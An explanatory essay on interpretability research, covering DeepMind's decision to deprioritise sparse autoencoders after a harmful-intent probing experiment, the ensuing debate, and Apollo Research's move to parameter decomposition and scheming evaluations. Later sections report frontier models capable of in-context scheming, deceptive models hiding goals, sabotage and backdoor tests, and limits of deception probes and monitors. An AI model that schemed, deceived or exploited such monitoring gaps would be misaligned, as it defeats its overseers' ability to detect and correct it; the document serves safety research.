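The experiment's most obvious limit is that the linear probe already scored 0.999. An SAE probe could have gained at most 0.001, so the experiment could show that it was worse or about equal, but not that it was usefully better. The same limit would apply to any other method. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes strengthening linear probes by giving the model a description of the monitoring task before reading its activations, but this could not have made a visible difference on DeepMind's test either.

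The high score may also mean that the test was easier than it looked. The team added jailbreaks to harmful prompts, so a probe that recognised jailbreaks in general would have scored higher on both the training and the OOD data, whether or not it recognised harm. A real monitor would also see role-play from users with innocent purposes.

Other work supports the finding that harmful intent is easy to detect from activations, though not quite as easy as in the DeepMind experiment. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports linear probes with an AUROC above 0.9 on both familiar and held-out data, and about 0.9 even from single early or late layers. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes trained on base models from four families stayed about as accurate on later versions of those models. On an independent set of prompts, however, the probes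 wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Those false alarms depend partly on the probe's threshold. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks prompts, so a probe can score 0.999 and still raise far too many false alarms if its developer chose the threshold on other data. The 2026 study found that thresholds did not carry over from one dataset to another. The OOD set included prompts that models often refuse by mistake, so DeepMind's linear probe must have ranked most of them correctly. But that result covers only one collection of prompts, so a company would still need to check the false-alarm rate on its own traffic.

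The experiment also covers only one concept in one model, with results from one layer. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested another concept, answerability, meaning whether a question has an answer in the material the model was given. This test is useful here because its baseline was not close to perfect. On familiar data, the best SAE latents had an accuracy of about 0.8 and linear probes about 0.9. Results varied greatly on unfamiliar datasets. A few latents matched the linear probe on one dataset, and both methods did much worse on another than elsewhere.

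Linear probes do not always generalise as well as they did for harmful intent, and a single latent can sometimes perform about as well. Smith and colleagues did not claim otherwise. They described their probing results as disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction.

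## DeepMind's decision and the dispute over what the result showed

The harmful-intent experiment was not the team's only reason for changing direction. In the same post, Smith and colleagues announced that they were deprioritising fundamental SAE research "for the moment" but would keep SAEs as one tool among others. They thought SAEs were unlikely to be a game-changer for interpretability and speculated that the field had invested somewhat too much in them, but they did not think SAEs were useless or that everybody should stop working on them.

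### What the team stopped and what it kept

Google DeepMind's team used "fundamental research" to mean work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. This work covered both of the main goals the team had set itself a year earlier.

The post includes a good example of the work they were putting down. JumpReLU SAEs have a penalty on L0, the average number of active latents. If latent $i$ fires on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, the average L0 is the sum of all the $p_i$, so the penalty treats two latents that each fire on 10% of tokens exactly like one that fires on 19% and another that fires on 1%. Some latents end up firing very often, and these frequently seem to have no clear meaning. The team tried adding a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

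$$\lambda \sum_i \left( p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0} \right)$$

With $p_0 = 0.1$, the penalty is now $0.40\lambda$ for the even pair and $0.56\lambda$ for the uneven pair, so training discourages latents that fire very often. The change removed most of these latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. But the team had not tested the new SAEs on probing or steering, and worried that the penalty might just split each such latent into several that fired less often but were no easier to interpret. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where the team had posted its results, suggested that the frequently firing latents might together represent a multidimensional concept, which the penalty would break up. One of the researchers replied that something like this was quite plausible, and that they would probably have checked further if they had been continuing with SAEs.

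Smith and colleagues recommended that researchers who continued working on SAEs put much less effort into the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They wanted researchers to take a known defect, work out why it happens, and verify that a proposed change reduces it. They also saw value in SAEs that took less compute to train, even if they were slightly worse, and in other ways of clustering activations.

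The team planned to work on three other subjects. One was model diffing, which compares two versions of a model to find what changed, for example during fine-tuning. Another was model organisms of deception, which are models trained to deceive so that researchers can study them. The last was "thinking" models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

DeepMind continued to work on interpretability, including SAEs, after the announcement. Smith and colleagues explicitly said they were not committing to give up on SAEs. They could imagine returning if they found an important and tractable direction, or if somebody made significant progress on the core problems. They were still particularly keen on using SAEs to investigate mysterious failures in models. The team's list of posts, *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, includes an advertisement by Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda for applied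 interpretability researchers. Later in 2025, the team trained a new collection of SAEs, Gemma Scope 2.

### From one bad result to a change of plan

Nanda later wrote that it was awkward to announce his overall change of view alongside one experiment that contributed to it, though he admitted that the experiment was more emotionally salient. Some steps in the full argument are stronger than others.

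The team assumed that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious problems, they should already let people do something new. This assumption is unreliable for research in general, because many techniques were useless for years before they became useful. It is reasonable for the modest hope about SAEs, but not for enumerative safety, which can't be checked early in this way.

The team ran its own test of the premise, using SAE probes to detect harmful intent. Smith and colleagues did not know why the SAE probes did worse, but they argued that the result was evidence against SAEs as a practical tool whatever the reason. That seems right for harmful intent, but the result is weak evidence about other tasks, which is why they did not think it was enough to justify changing research direction.

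They therefore added the negative results of Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, Farrell and colleagues on unlearning, and Wu and colleagues on steering. They attribute their change of view to their own project and to "parallel external work", but only the steering study came from a separate group. Conmy co-wrote the unlearning paper, and Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote the probing paper. Their bias would have favored SAEs, though, because they had spent much of the previous year building them and had good reason to want them to succeed.

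The argument depends mostly on the absence of known successes. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs really were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat baselines. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of all serious attempts would succeed if SAEs were a big step forward, and a tenth would succeed if they were not. Each failure then multiplies the odds that SAEs are a big step forward by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the odds start even, four independent failures reduce them to about 1 to 10.

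The four failures were not independent, because most of the experiments used Gemma Scope SAEs. If a fault in those SAEs explained all four failures, they would count as little more than one, and the odds would fall only to about one to two. A single success would multiply the odds by 0.5/0.1, or 5, so odds of one to ten would become about one to two.

It therefore matters whether the known successes count. Smith and colleagues discounted Karvonen and colleagues' success at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, arguing that the few wins over clear baselines came from somewhat niche or contrived settings, with simple concepts that an SAE probably captures easily. "Niche" is fair, but "contrived" is too harsh, since the problem came from a company. Smith and colleagues also acknowledged some "signs of life" in unlearning for diffusion models (which generate images), auditing language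 models, and generating hypotheses about labelled text.

The one-half is the least certain of the invented numbers. If even an excellent SAE would usually lose on the tasks that people happened to choose, losing on them is hardly evidence against SAEs. Smith and colleagues compared themselves to people with a hammer looking for a nail, and said it was unexpectedly hard to decide how much any success or failure should change their minds.

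This part of the argument rests on defects in SAEs themselves, which do not depend on the choice of task. Explaining what changed his mind, Nanda listed absorption, missing features, latents that look like combinations of simpler ones, and low sensitivity, meaning that a latent often stays silent on text that fits its description. Smith and colleagues suggest typing an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia as an informal check. The latents that activate do not seem to fit a crisp explanation perfectly.

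Finally, Smith and colleagues suggested that, because SAEs were "not a game-changer", the field was "over-invested" in them. They thought the large investment made most sense if SAEs were going to transform everything else people wanted to do with interpretability. They were similarly pessimistic about related techniques, such as transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes rather than reconstructing its activations, and crosscoders, which share one set of latents across several layers or models. But they didn't estimate how much the field was spending or what it would gain from spending the money elsewhere, so the claim of over-investment is speculative, as they presented it.

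### Whether a labelled task can test an unsupervised method

Some readers thought the experiment had favoured the linear probe from the start. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that a linear probe is in some sense the best possible tool for finding a concept when clean labels for it are available. An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain information that the activations lack. And since the encoder is nearly linear, the commenter argued, a probe on the latents can learn only some of the functions that a linear probe on the activations can.

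The point about information is correct, but the one about functions is slightly too strong because the encoder has a ReLU. If one latent responds to a direction and another responds to its opposite, their sum measures how far an activation lies from zero along that line, which no linear probe on the raw activations can compute. Still, a probe restricted to a few latents clearly has less information available.

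The team had accepted this handicap on familiar prompts and hoped it would become an advantage on unfamiliar ones. Nanda added that he would have been happy with an SAE probe that came a close second, but the size of the gap bothered him.

A deeper version of the objection came up in an exchange on X, which Marks copied into the LessWrong comments. Tom McGrath, a co-founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, began the exchange by saying he was confused, perhaps because he and the team disagreed about what fundamental SAE research was and what interpretability was for. He preferred to talk about "interpreter models" because he was committed to the goal, not the details of a method. He was excited about them because he considered unsupervised learning extremely powerful and the only way to learn something new.

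Nanda answered that people had originally hoped SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent those concepts crisply, and ideally decompose the activations completely. He thought SAEs still looked promising for finding new concepts, though that was a weaker claim on its own. The team had tested the other two hopes, and he thought a complete and crisp decomposition into interpretable concepts should have done better at detecting harmful intent.

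The two men disagreed less than it seems. Both valued discovery, and McGrath's broad category of interpreter models could include whatever replaced SAEs. But his claim that only unsupervised learning can reveal anything new may be too strong. Kantamneni and colleagues found that an ordinary supervised probe could expose the same dataset flaws as SAE latents, although they had first found the flaws through the latents.

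Sam Marks, who had co-led the work on SHIFT and was now at Anthropic, disagreed with Nanda about what the experiment tested. Even if an SAE captured everything in the activations and every latent was understandable, he would not expect sparse probes on its latents to generalise much better than dense probes. In his view, the team had tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which isn't really a claim about SAEs or even about neural networks. He thought this hypothesis might have been true, found the arguments for it somewhat weak, and was glad somebody had checked.

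Smith and colleagues had partly conceded this in their post, and Marks seems to be right about the sparse probes. But his objection does not apply to the team's other measurement, in which a linear probe with no sparsity limit did worse on unfamiliar prompts when it read the SAE's whole reconstruction than when it read the original activation. If the decomposition had been complete, the reconstruction would have equalled the original activation and the two probes would have scored the same. The experiment therefore tested completeness, and the SAEs failed, even if it could not test whether their concepts were crisp.

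### Whose concept of harm the SAE should find

The LessWrong commenter also wondered whether the model represents a concept slightly different from harmful intent as the datasets define it. This concept, which the commenter called "schmarmful intent", might have a correlation of 0.98 with the labels, so a sparse probe that relied on it would do well on the training data. The probe could still fail on new kinds of prompts where the two concepts differ, even though the SAE had described the model correctly.

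The commenter compared this to a general who recruits foreign troops with their own idea of honour. The general needs to understand that idea to predict what the soldiers will do, but understanding it may be of little help in making them behave honourably by the general's own standards. On this view, interpretability researchers should want to find the model's concept, and a fairer test would use the SAE to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt.

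In his reply to Marks, Nanda took a large gap to mean that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's true concepts or because the SAEs were bad. He argued that if anyone wants to justify SAEs on practical grounds, the SAEs should work on tasks that people care about, such as detecting harmful intent.

That answers the objection for anyone building a monitor, who needs to catch harmful requests as the company defines them, but not for a researcher who wants to know why a model refused. A dense probe's success is slightly suspect for the researcher's purpose, because the probe may have learned a direction that matches the labels but plays no part in the model's decision. The experiment couldn't check this because it never changed the activations to see what the model would do.

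### Concepts for which nobody has the right labels

Marks thought that interpretability researchers had chosen their applications badly and that other applications were the useful ones. He attributed perhaps 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems that nobody had anticipated. He thought most of the rest would come from overseeing a model's cognition when no data isolates the part that matters.

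He gave the example of a model that, when answering questions, might be reporting either what it believes is correct or what it expects the human to believe. The two answers are the same whenever the human is right and the model knows it. Training a linear probe to distinguish them would require examples labelled as cases where the human is wrong, and people can't label their own mistakes while they are still making them. A linear probe therefore has no advantage here.

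SHIFT was his existing example. In the professor-and-nurse task, a person could notice that the classifier relied on gender and then remove that reliance. He was more impressed by the second step, because it didn't require labelled data for gender. He knew of only one other kind of technique that could do this without such labels, the concept bottleneck, which he considered arguably a form of interpretability too.

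The evidence for this is weaker than the argument for it. In *All of Sam Marks's Comments + Replies*, Marks accepted a critic's finding that other methods can match SHIFT's performance on that task when given the same information. He concluded that the task was easier than he had expected and became less confident that SHIFT would succeed on a harder one. He did not think this damaged the case for using interpretability on such problems.

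Another commenter doubted that such problems would arise in practice, arguing that interpretability takes a lot of work and that a team willing to put the same work into collecting data could probably produce examples that separate the wanted behaviour from the unwanted one. This is convincing for gender and profession, because a team can find biographies of male nurses. It is also possible to some extent for Marks's other example. Experimenters could hide part of the evidence from the people judging a model's answers and label the mistakes that result. But that requires questions whose answers the experimenters know, and a probe trained on them might not work on questions that no human can answer.

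DeepMind's result has little bearing on this dispute because the team had thousands of labelled prompts. Marks said he would accept one kind of probing experiment as a fair test of something he believed in, in which a person reads the latents and decides which ones the probe may use. Restricting a probe to a few latents without this step leaves out the human understanding that was supposed to help.

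### How much accuracy the hopes required

One of the DeepMind researchers apparently wrote the next reply on LessWrong, comparing SAEs to clustering algorithms. Like other unsupervised methods, they can give a quick first impression of a model or dataset, but they often divide it up inconveniently and leave strange omissions that somebody has to correct by hand. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, a supervised method will probably work better. The writer also asked whether SAEs generate hypotheses any better than techniques that need no access to a model's internals and no expensive training beforehand, which the earlier tests had mostly not addressed.

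Marks agreed with most of this, and said it had made him notice that many other people, perhaps most, had been excited about SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety. That goal requires an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes. He thought those people probably did need to revise their views substantially.

He had never shared that hope. In April 2024 he said a core thesis of his research was that a poor understanding of a model's cognition might already be enough for safety applications. He wasn't sure that exhaustive and accurate interpretability would be much more useful than the vague kind. He was happy to think of SAEs as a fancy way to cluster activations and loosely link the clusters to mechanisms inside the model.

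Marks never needed a complete list of features, so the evidence about absorption and missing features doesn't undermine his position. The tests against baselines still apply, because if vague understanding is enough to be useful, people should be able to use it now, which Marks explicitly accepts. He and the DeepMind team therefore began from nearly the same premise and disagreed about which tasks would test it. Nanda granted that the choice of tasks could have been much better and asked for suggestions.

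### Evidence against SAEs and evidence against interpretability

Marks also argued that Nanda's conclusion was too narrow. He thought some of the evidence should make people less optimistic about interpretability as a whole.

| Evidence | What Marks thinks it counts against |
|---|---|
| SAEs reconstruct activations poorly or have fuzzy latents | SAEs |
| Linear probes also reveal flaws in datasets | Mostly SAEs, because other interpretability methods get the credit |
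| Searching the training data by meaning works well for finding a model's hidden objective | Almost entirely interpretability as a whole |
| An obvious method from outside interpretability beats SAEs | Interpretability as a whole |

The hidden objective comes from an exercise in which Marks and others trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked teams of auditors to discover it. SAEs had looked useful for this until searching the training data turned out to be a good baseline.

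Everything then depends on how one classifies the linear probe. Marks does not count it as an interpretability technique if people only use it as a classifier and never do anything with the direction it finds. By that rule DeepMind's result belongs in the last row of the table, and he did call it a mistake to present the result as a limitation of SAEs rather than of interpretability in general. (He added that there had been no strong reason to expect interpretability to help with this task in the first place.)

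His rule makes sense if interpretability means understanding how a model works. The team's probe could detect harmful intent almost perfectly without explaining how the model recognises it. But the probe read the model's activations, and the team did not compare it with a method that doesn't use them, so its success doesn't show that developers could do without activations.

Conmy agreed with most of what Marks had written. He had become more pessimistic about interpretability in general, and he had done little mechanistic work since the first experiments, having moved to model internals and evaluations. He also thought SAEs were still delivering too little for the effort the field put into them, even counting the latest work on cross-layer transcoders, a relative of SAEs that tracks how features in one layer contribute to later ones. He found that work exciting but saw many "ifs" between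 it and a real benefit to safety.

Members of the same team drew different lessons from much the same evidence. Nanda's reasons were mostly about SAEs, while Conmy had changed his mind about the wider field. Nanda also said the team disagreed about how much weight to give the probing experiment alone. The researcher who compared SAEs to clustering largely accepted Marks's broader conclusion but still thought interpretability was worth pursuing, because methods that don't need access to a model's internals may explain today's models well enough but fail on later ones.

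### Method and difficulty in the March 2025 text

The announcement is mostly about a method. Smith and colleagues still called interpreting the concepts in a model's activations a crucial problem and said they would be excited to see progress on it. They drew no conclusion about whether alignment was harder than they had thought.

The DeepMind team expressed doubt about the more ambitious goal of interpretability. They wrote that one approach is to assume there is a crisp, human-comprehensible truth about what happens inside a model, and to build techniques that uncover it. For SAEs, this would mean finding a canonical set of true concepts. They thought current SAEs were clearly far from doing so, and that it was unclear whether such "true concepts" exist.

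If they don't exist, neither a better SAE nor any other tool would find them. This doubt is about how hard complete reverse engineering is, or whether it is a coherent aim at all, so it goes beyond a preference for linear probes. The team did not need to resolve it to make its decision, because it thought an approximate account of a model could still be useful.

Smith and colleagues were also pessimistic that researchers could fix every flaw that would stop SAEs from capturing true concepts, if such concepts exist. But they cautioned that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones, and therefore hard to say with confidence which flaws future SAEs will have. For example, absorption had looked like a direct consequence of rewarding sparsity, but Matryoshka SAEs, which they described as a fairly incremental change to the training loss, seemed to have reduced it substantially.

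## Apollo Research's move from interpretability to evaluations, 2023 to 2026

Apollo Research turned away from SAEs before Google DeepMind did. By March 2025, when Smith and colleagues at DeepMind announced their decision, Apollo's interpretability researchers had spent about nine months on a replacement that decomposes a network's weights instead of its activations. The team explained in detail why it gave up on SAEs, but neither Apollo nor Lee Sharkey, who led the team, seems to have publicly explained why Apollo's interpretability work ended.

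### Interpretability as part of an evaluations plan

Apollo launched in London in May 2023 with a team of eight, including Marius Hobbhahn as chief executive and Sharkey as research and strategy lead. In its launch announcement, it called itself an evaluations organisation and said its main target was strategic deception by models that only seem aligned. Half of its agenda was behavioural tests that would break deception down into component abilities and measure each one, and the other half was interpretability.

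Apollo included interpretability in its research because it expected sufficiently capable models to fool every behavioural evaluation. An auditor would then need some access to a model's internals. But Apollo did not think interpretability was ready for use on state-of-the-art models, so it worked on interpretability and behavioural evaluations separately and hoped to combine them later.

The interpretability researchers pursued two research directions, one based on an existing approach to superposition and the other on a new unsupervised method. They planned to scale up their experiments and "fail fast", so that they could either put more work into an approach or drop it. They also wanted to set challenges for interpretability tools, such as finding a backdoor hidden in a model. They made these plans more than a year before other groups began testing SAEs widely against simple baselines.

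Apollo had enough money to start but estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year, and it paid less than competitive salaries. It considered selling audits or interpretability tools but worried about the incentives this would create.

### Training an SAE on the model's output

Apollo's main contribution to SAE research came in May 2024. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) argued that ordinary SAEs have the wrong training target, because reconstruction error measures how much of an activation the SAE reproduces, whether or not the model uses it.

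Suppose an activation contains two signals at right angles to each other. The first has a strength of 3, but no later layer uses it. The second has a strength of 1 and determines the next word. Dropping the first adds 9 to the squared error, while dropping the second adds 1. An SAE limited to one active latent will therefore keep the first signal, even though it doesn't affect the output.

An end-to-end SAE avoids this by training on the model's predictions. The researchers put the SAE's output in place of the original activation, run the rest of the model, and compare the resulting probabilities for the next token, $\hat{y}$, with the original ones, $y$:

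$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|f\|_1$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the second is the usual sparsity penalty. Dropping the strong but useless signal no longer increases the loss.

This target has a loophole, because the SAE could reach the right prediction by sending the later layers down a path that the original model never takes. To discourage this, the team trained a third kind of SAE with an extra term for the reconstruction error at every later layer. It then compared one SAE of each kind, all trained on layer 6 of GPT-2 small (an old and fairly small language model) and all doing roughly similar damage to its predictions:

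| What the SAE learns to match | Active latents per token (L0) | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and all later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training on the output cut the number of active latents by more than half. But the SAE trained only on the output reconstructed the later layers' activations much worse than an ordinary SAE did, and its latents were not robust to a change of random seed. The third kind of SAE kept most of the reduction in active latents while keeping the later layers' activations close to the original model's, and its latents were at least as interpretable as those of an ordinary SAE.

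End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary SAE training. The researchers tested whether the extra computation explained the gain by giving ordinary SAEs more latents or twice as much data, and neither noticeably helped. End-to-end latents also pointed in directions more distinct from one another, which suggests less feature splitting.

These results support the complaint, which Smith and colleagues repeated ten months later, that SAE researchers were optimising the wrong thing. The results are weaker evidence that the new SAEs were useful, because the main score, damage to the model's predictions, is very close to the quantity that end-to-end training minimises. The researchers acknowledged this worry and answered that a better explanation of a network should account for more of its performance. That is a fair definition of a good explanation, but it doesn't show that anyone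 could do more with these latents than with a linear probe.

### The Local Interaction Basis

The newer approach, described in *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), did worse. It started from the possibility that a network has no more features than dimensions and stores them along directions that don't line up with its neurons. If so, rotating the activations to align with those directions would be enough to find the features, without an SAE's thousands of extra latents.

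Their method finds the rotation in two steps. It first uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the directions along which data varies most. It discards directions that hardly vary and puts the rest on an equal scale. It then calculates how strongly each remaining direction affects the next layer, discards those with no effect, and chooses axes that should make the connections between layers as sparse as possible. The researchers can then draw the network as a graph of features and connections, and look for clusters that might be separate circuits.

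They tested this on two toy models, one for modular addition and one for classifying small images, and on two language models. In the toy models, the method was better than PCA alone at isolating the features that mattered to the computation, and in the image model the features also had sparser connections. In the language models, the connections stayed fairly dense and the features were no easier to interpret than PCA's.

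A rotation cannot produce more directions than the space has dimensions. In the triangle example, it would have only two directions to describe Korean, law and code, so it would fail whichever two were used. The negative result on language models is therefore roughly what one would expect if superposition is real. It is evidence against one assumption about how networks store features, but it provides little evidence about whether interpretability in general is too hard.

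In its first annual update, Apollo Research (2024) drew practical lessons from the failure. It admitted that it had tried to scale the method to large models before it was sure of its results on toy models. It had also tried to develop a new framework and technique in about nine months, which made it hard to check the parts separately. For the first six months, it had kept its interpretability work private for fear of speeding up AI capabilities, and the lack of outside feedback did more harm than it expected.

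In the update, Apollo was still hopeful about SAEs but thought interpretability might need further fundamental progress. The ideas it was exploring included a connection between sparse coding and the geometry of the loss landscape, which describes how a network's error changes as its weights change.

### Why the team moved from activations to weights

Over the next six months, the team stopped treating SAEs as a foundation for its work. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (13 December 2024) describes practical and theoretical limits of sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, and says that the team had spent half a year on a replacement, then called Sparse Parameter Decomposition. This evidently became Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which the team published in January 2025.

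DeepMind's experiment and most of the other tests against baselines came out later, so the team was not reacting to them. It had a more basic objection, which was that even a perfect list of the concepts in a model's activations would not explain how the model's parameters (its weights) compute them. The team wanted to describe that computation, and activations are only its results.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) explain why it is hard to work out a network's computations from its SAE latents. Researchers can train SAEs on two neighbouring layers and study how the latents in the first produce those in the second. But nothing in the training makes these connections sparse, so each latent may depend on a great many others. Feature splitting in larger SAEs multiplies the connections, so the description of a very simple layer can grow without limit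 even though the layer has not changed.

Another reason, Sharkey told the podcast host Daniel Filan, was that he wanted a method that would work on any architecture without modification. He had worked with several junior researchers on decomposing attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. They could make some progress by adding an SAE in one place and a transcoder in another, but he found this conceptually unsatisfying.

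### Faithfulness, minimality and simplicity

APD treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, $\theta^*$, and tries to write it as a sum of $C$ components, each the same size as the original:

$$\theta^* \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c$$

There are endless ways to do this, so the method looks for components with three properties:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights.
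- **Minimality:** the network needs as few components as possible to process any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component uses as little computational machinery as possible. In practice, its weight matrices should have a low rank, meaning that they act on few independent directions.

The triangle of Korean, law and code shows why all three are needed. Write the three directions as the columns of a matrix $W$, which the model uses both to store the concepts and to read them back. A natural decomposition gives each concept its own component:

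$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.87 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}$$

Given a text about law, the second component alone produces exactly the same output as the whole matrix. The other two would only have added the negative readings that ReLU removes. Other decompositions are just as faithful but do worse on the remaining aims:

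| Decomposition of $W$ | Components needed for a law text | Their total rank |
|---|---|---|
| The whole matrix as one component | 1 | 2 |
| One component per neuron | 2 | 2 |
| One component per concept | 1 | 1 |

Standard matrix methods cannot find the best answer. Singular value decomposition, for example, returns no more components than the matrix's rank, which is two here.

Faithfulness also discourages APD from adding a "Korean law" component alongside those for Korean and law, as an SAE can do with its latents. If APD added a component containing both the Korean and law columns, the sum would no longer equal $W$ unless the separate Korean and law components shrank, and then they wouldn't work properly on their own. Braun and colleagues therefore expect APD to avoid feature splitting. They also expect it to keep a multidimensional concept, such as the circle of weekdays, in a single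 component, but they left testing this for later.

APD has to find the components without being given the concepts in advance. For each input, it first runs the original network and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then runs the network again with only the $k$ most important components (in practice, an average of $k$ per input across a batch) and adjusts them so that the second output matches the first. One further loss penalises any gap between the sum of the components and the original weights, and another penalises components whose matrices have a higher rank than necessary. Rank changes in whole-number steps, so APD penalises a smooth substitute, just as an SAE uses the L1 norm in place of L0.

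### What APD recovered, and at what cost

The team tested APD on toy models whose correct components it knew. In a version of the triangle model with 40 features and 10 dimensions, it compared each column of the original matrix with the closest column among the learned components. The average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means the directions are identical. The learned columns were about 6% too short, similar to the shrinkage in SAEs.

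A second model had to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons, so every neuron took part in several of them. APD still found components that each computed one function. To check this, the researchers switched off half of the components at random. The output barely changed unless the component responsible for the current input was among them, in which case the error rose sharply. However, some components had partly taken on a second function, more often when the team spread the 50 neurons over two layers.

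These experiments are better tests than SAEs usually get, because the researchers knew which mechanisms the method should find. However, they also relied on that knowledge to choose APD's settings, to which the method is very sensitive. Sharkey told Filan in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that the team could search for a value of $k$ that produced the known mechanisms. Somebody decomposing a real language model would have no known answer to check the result against. The experiments therefore show that APD can find the right decomposition, but not that a researcher could recognise it without already knowing the answer.

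The other obstacle was the compute and memory required. Every component takes up as much memory as the whole network, and each training step requires two forward and two backward passes. Braun and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, these requirements grow with the square of the number of parameters, so even a tiny model with a million parameters could require storing on the order of a trillion numbers. They expected more efficient versions to be possible, since most components should have a low rank and take up few layers. They also pointed out that SAEs are only efficient one layer at a time, and that reverse engineering a network with them would mean training SAEs for every layer and then working out all the connections.

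Filan objected that the toy models tested whether APD could find how a network represents things, when its purpose was to find how the network computes. Sharkey agreed that this was reasonable and said the team had found it hard to build models with several computational steps and a known right answer.

Filan's second objection was that a method that looks only at which parts each situation needs might treat a car's steering wheel and speedometer as one mechanism, because they are always active together when the car is running. Sharkey accepted that APD can separate mechanisms only if some inputs distinguish them. So if a model's mechanism for deceiving people were active only alongside some harmless mechanism in the researchers' data, APD would have no basis for separating them.

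Even so, Sharkey was much more satisfied with APD than with SAEs. He doubted that humans would ever understand everything in a network, but thought that good components would give researchers a reliable basis for investigating something specific, such as deception. When asked how long it might take APD to explain why SAE latents are arranged as they are, he guessed between three months and three years.

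The Apollo team replaced SAEs with a more ambitious approach, returning to toy models to look for a better theory and accepting that useful results on large models were further away. DeepMind's researchers, by contrast, responded to the flaws in SAEs by looking for tasks where partial understanding would already be useful.

### Scheming, and probes for deception

The evaluations team, by contrast, was getting results on the newest models. For the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Apollo showed that a language model under pressure can strategically deceive its user. By late 2024, it was testing OpenAI's o1 before release. It reported that several frontier models were capable of in-context scheming, in which a model hides an aim that comes from its instructions and situation.

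Apollo had described three ways a developer could argue that a model was safe: the model is unable to scheme, it could scheme but is unable to do serious harm that way, or the developer's controls would hold even if it tried. Apollo concluded that developers could no longer rely on the first as a general argument. It recommended that they monitor the written reasoning of their most capable models for signs of scheming.

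Apollo's planned work for 2025 did not require reading models' activations. It would spend the first half of the year mainly on the second argument, testing whether models could sabotage AI research inside a company. One proposed test was whether a model could train a complex backdoor into another AI system. From around the second quarter, Apollo would turn to the third argument and test safeguards on the assumption that the model was scheming.

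The interpretability work closest to Apollo's evaluations was a project on detecting deception in AI agents from their internals. The team tried several methods and was particularly interested in whether simple probes would generalize to realistic settings in which a model acts on its own. In December 2024, the team's preliminary view was that such probes could be one of several layers of defence but were not reliable enough alone.

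That verdict is more cautious than DeepMind's near-perfect score for harmful requests would suggest, but the tasks differ. A harmful request is visible in the user's text, while a deceptive answer may look exactly like an honest mistake and differ only in the model's internal state. Work on probes continued into the spring. GreaterWrong's *apollo research org*, a list of forum posts connected with Apollo, includes an April 2025 post by Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of APD, on training probes token by token.

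### The search for a large funder

At the end of 2024, Apollo wanted to do more interpretability research. It argued that most research in the field followed directions chosen by frontier AI companies, and that an organisation independent of them should develop and criticise the methods. Apollo said it would like to become that organisation and was looking for a large funder.

This hope had some basis. A large philanthropic donor had commissioned Apollo to propose a programme to support the field of mechanistic interpretability. The review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, which lists six authors from Apollo, began as a survey for this proposal.

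On average, Apollo had kept enough money to cover nine months of costs without new income, and it aimed never to fall below six. It had income from contracts with governments and AI companies, and it had hired five people in half a year, all of them its first choices. But it was still looking for a recurring seven-figure commitment from a philanthropic funder, and its leaders were spending so much time raising money that their technical work suffered.

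Salaries were a persistent problem for Apollo. In its May 2024 update, it said that limited funding made it harder to hire and retain people, some of whom had gone to industry instead. In December, it wrote that it wanted to pay "less uncompetitive salaries".

### Departures and a new agenda

By June 2025, Sharkey had left Apollo for the interpretability company Goodfire. According to *Lee Sharkey*, his profile on the website of the research training programme MATS, he is a principal investigator at Goodfire and was a co-founder and the chief strategy officer of Apollo. Filan introduced him as having recently left Apollo but did not ask why, and Sharkey did not bring it up.

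Sharkey continued the research after he left. At the end of June he posted a paper on Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, a successor to APD, and in May 2026 Goodfire published his paper on decomposing the parameters of language models. Lucius Bushnaq, who shared first authorship of the APD paper and led the work on the Local Interaction Basis, has continued to work with him on parameter decomposition. The MATS page *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq* lists the two as joint mentors for researchers who want to work on it.

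Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) covers scheming research, monitoring and governance, and does not mention interpretability. Evaluations had dropped to Apollo's second priority, behind what it calls the science of scheming, the study of how training on longer tasks and models' growing awareness of their own situation affect their behaviour. Apollo argued that evaluating today's models could not show what the next generation would do.

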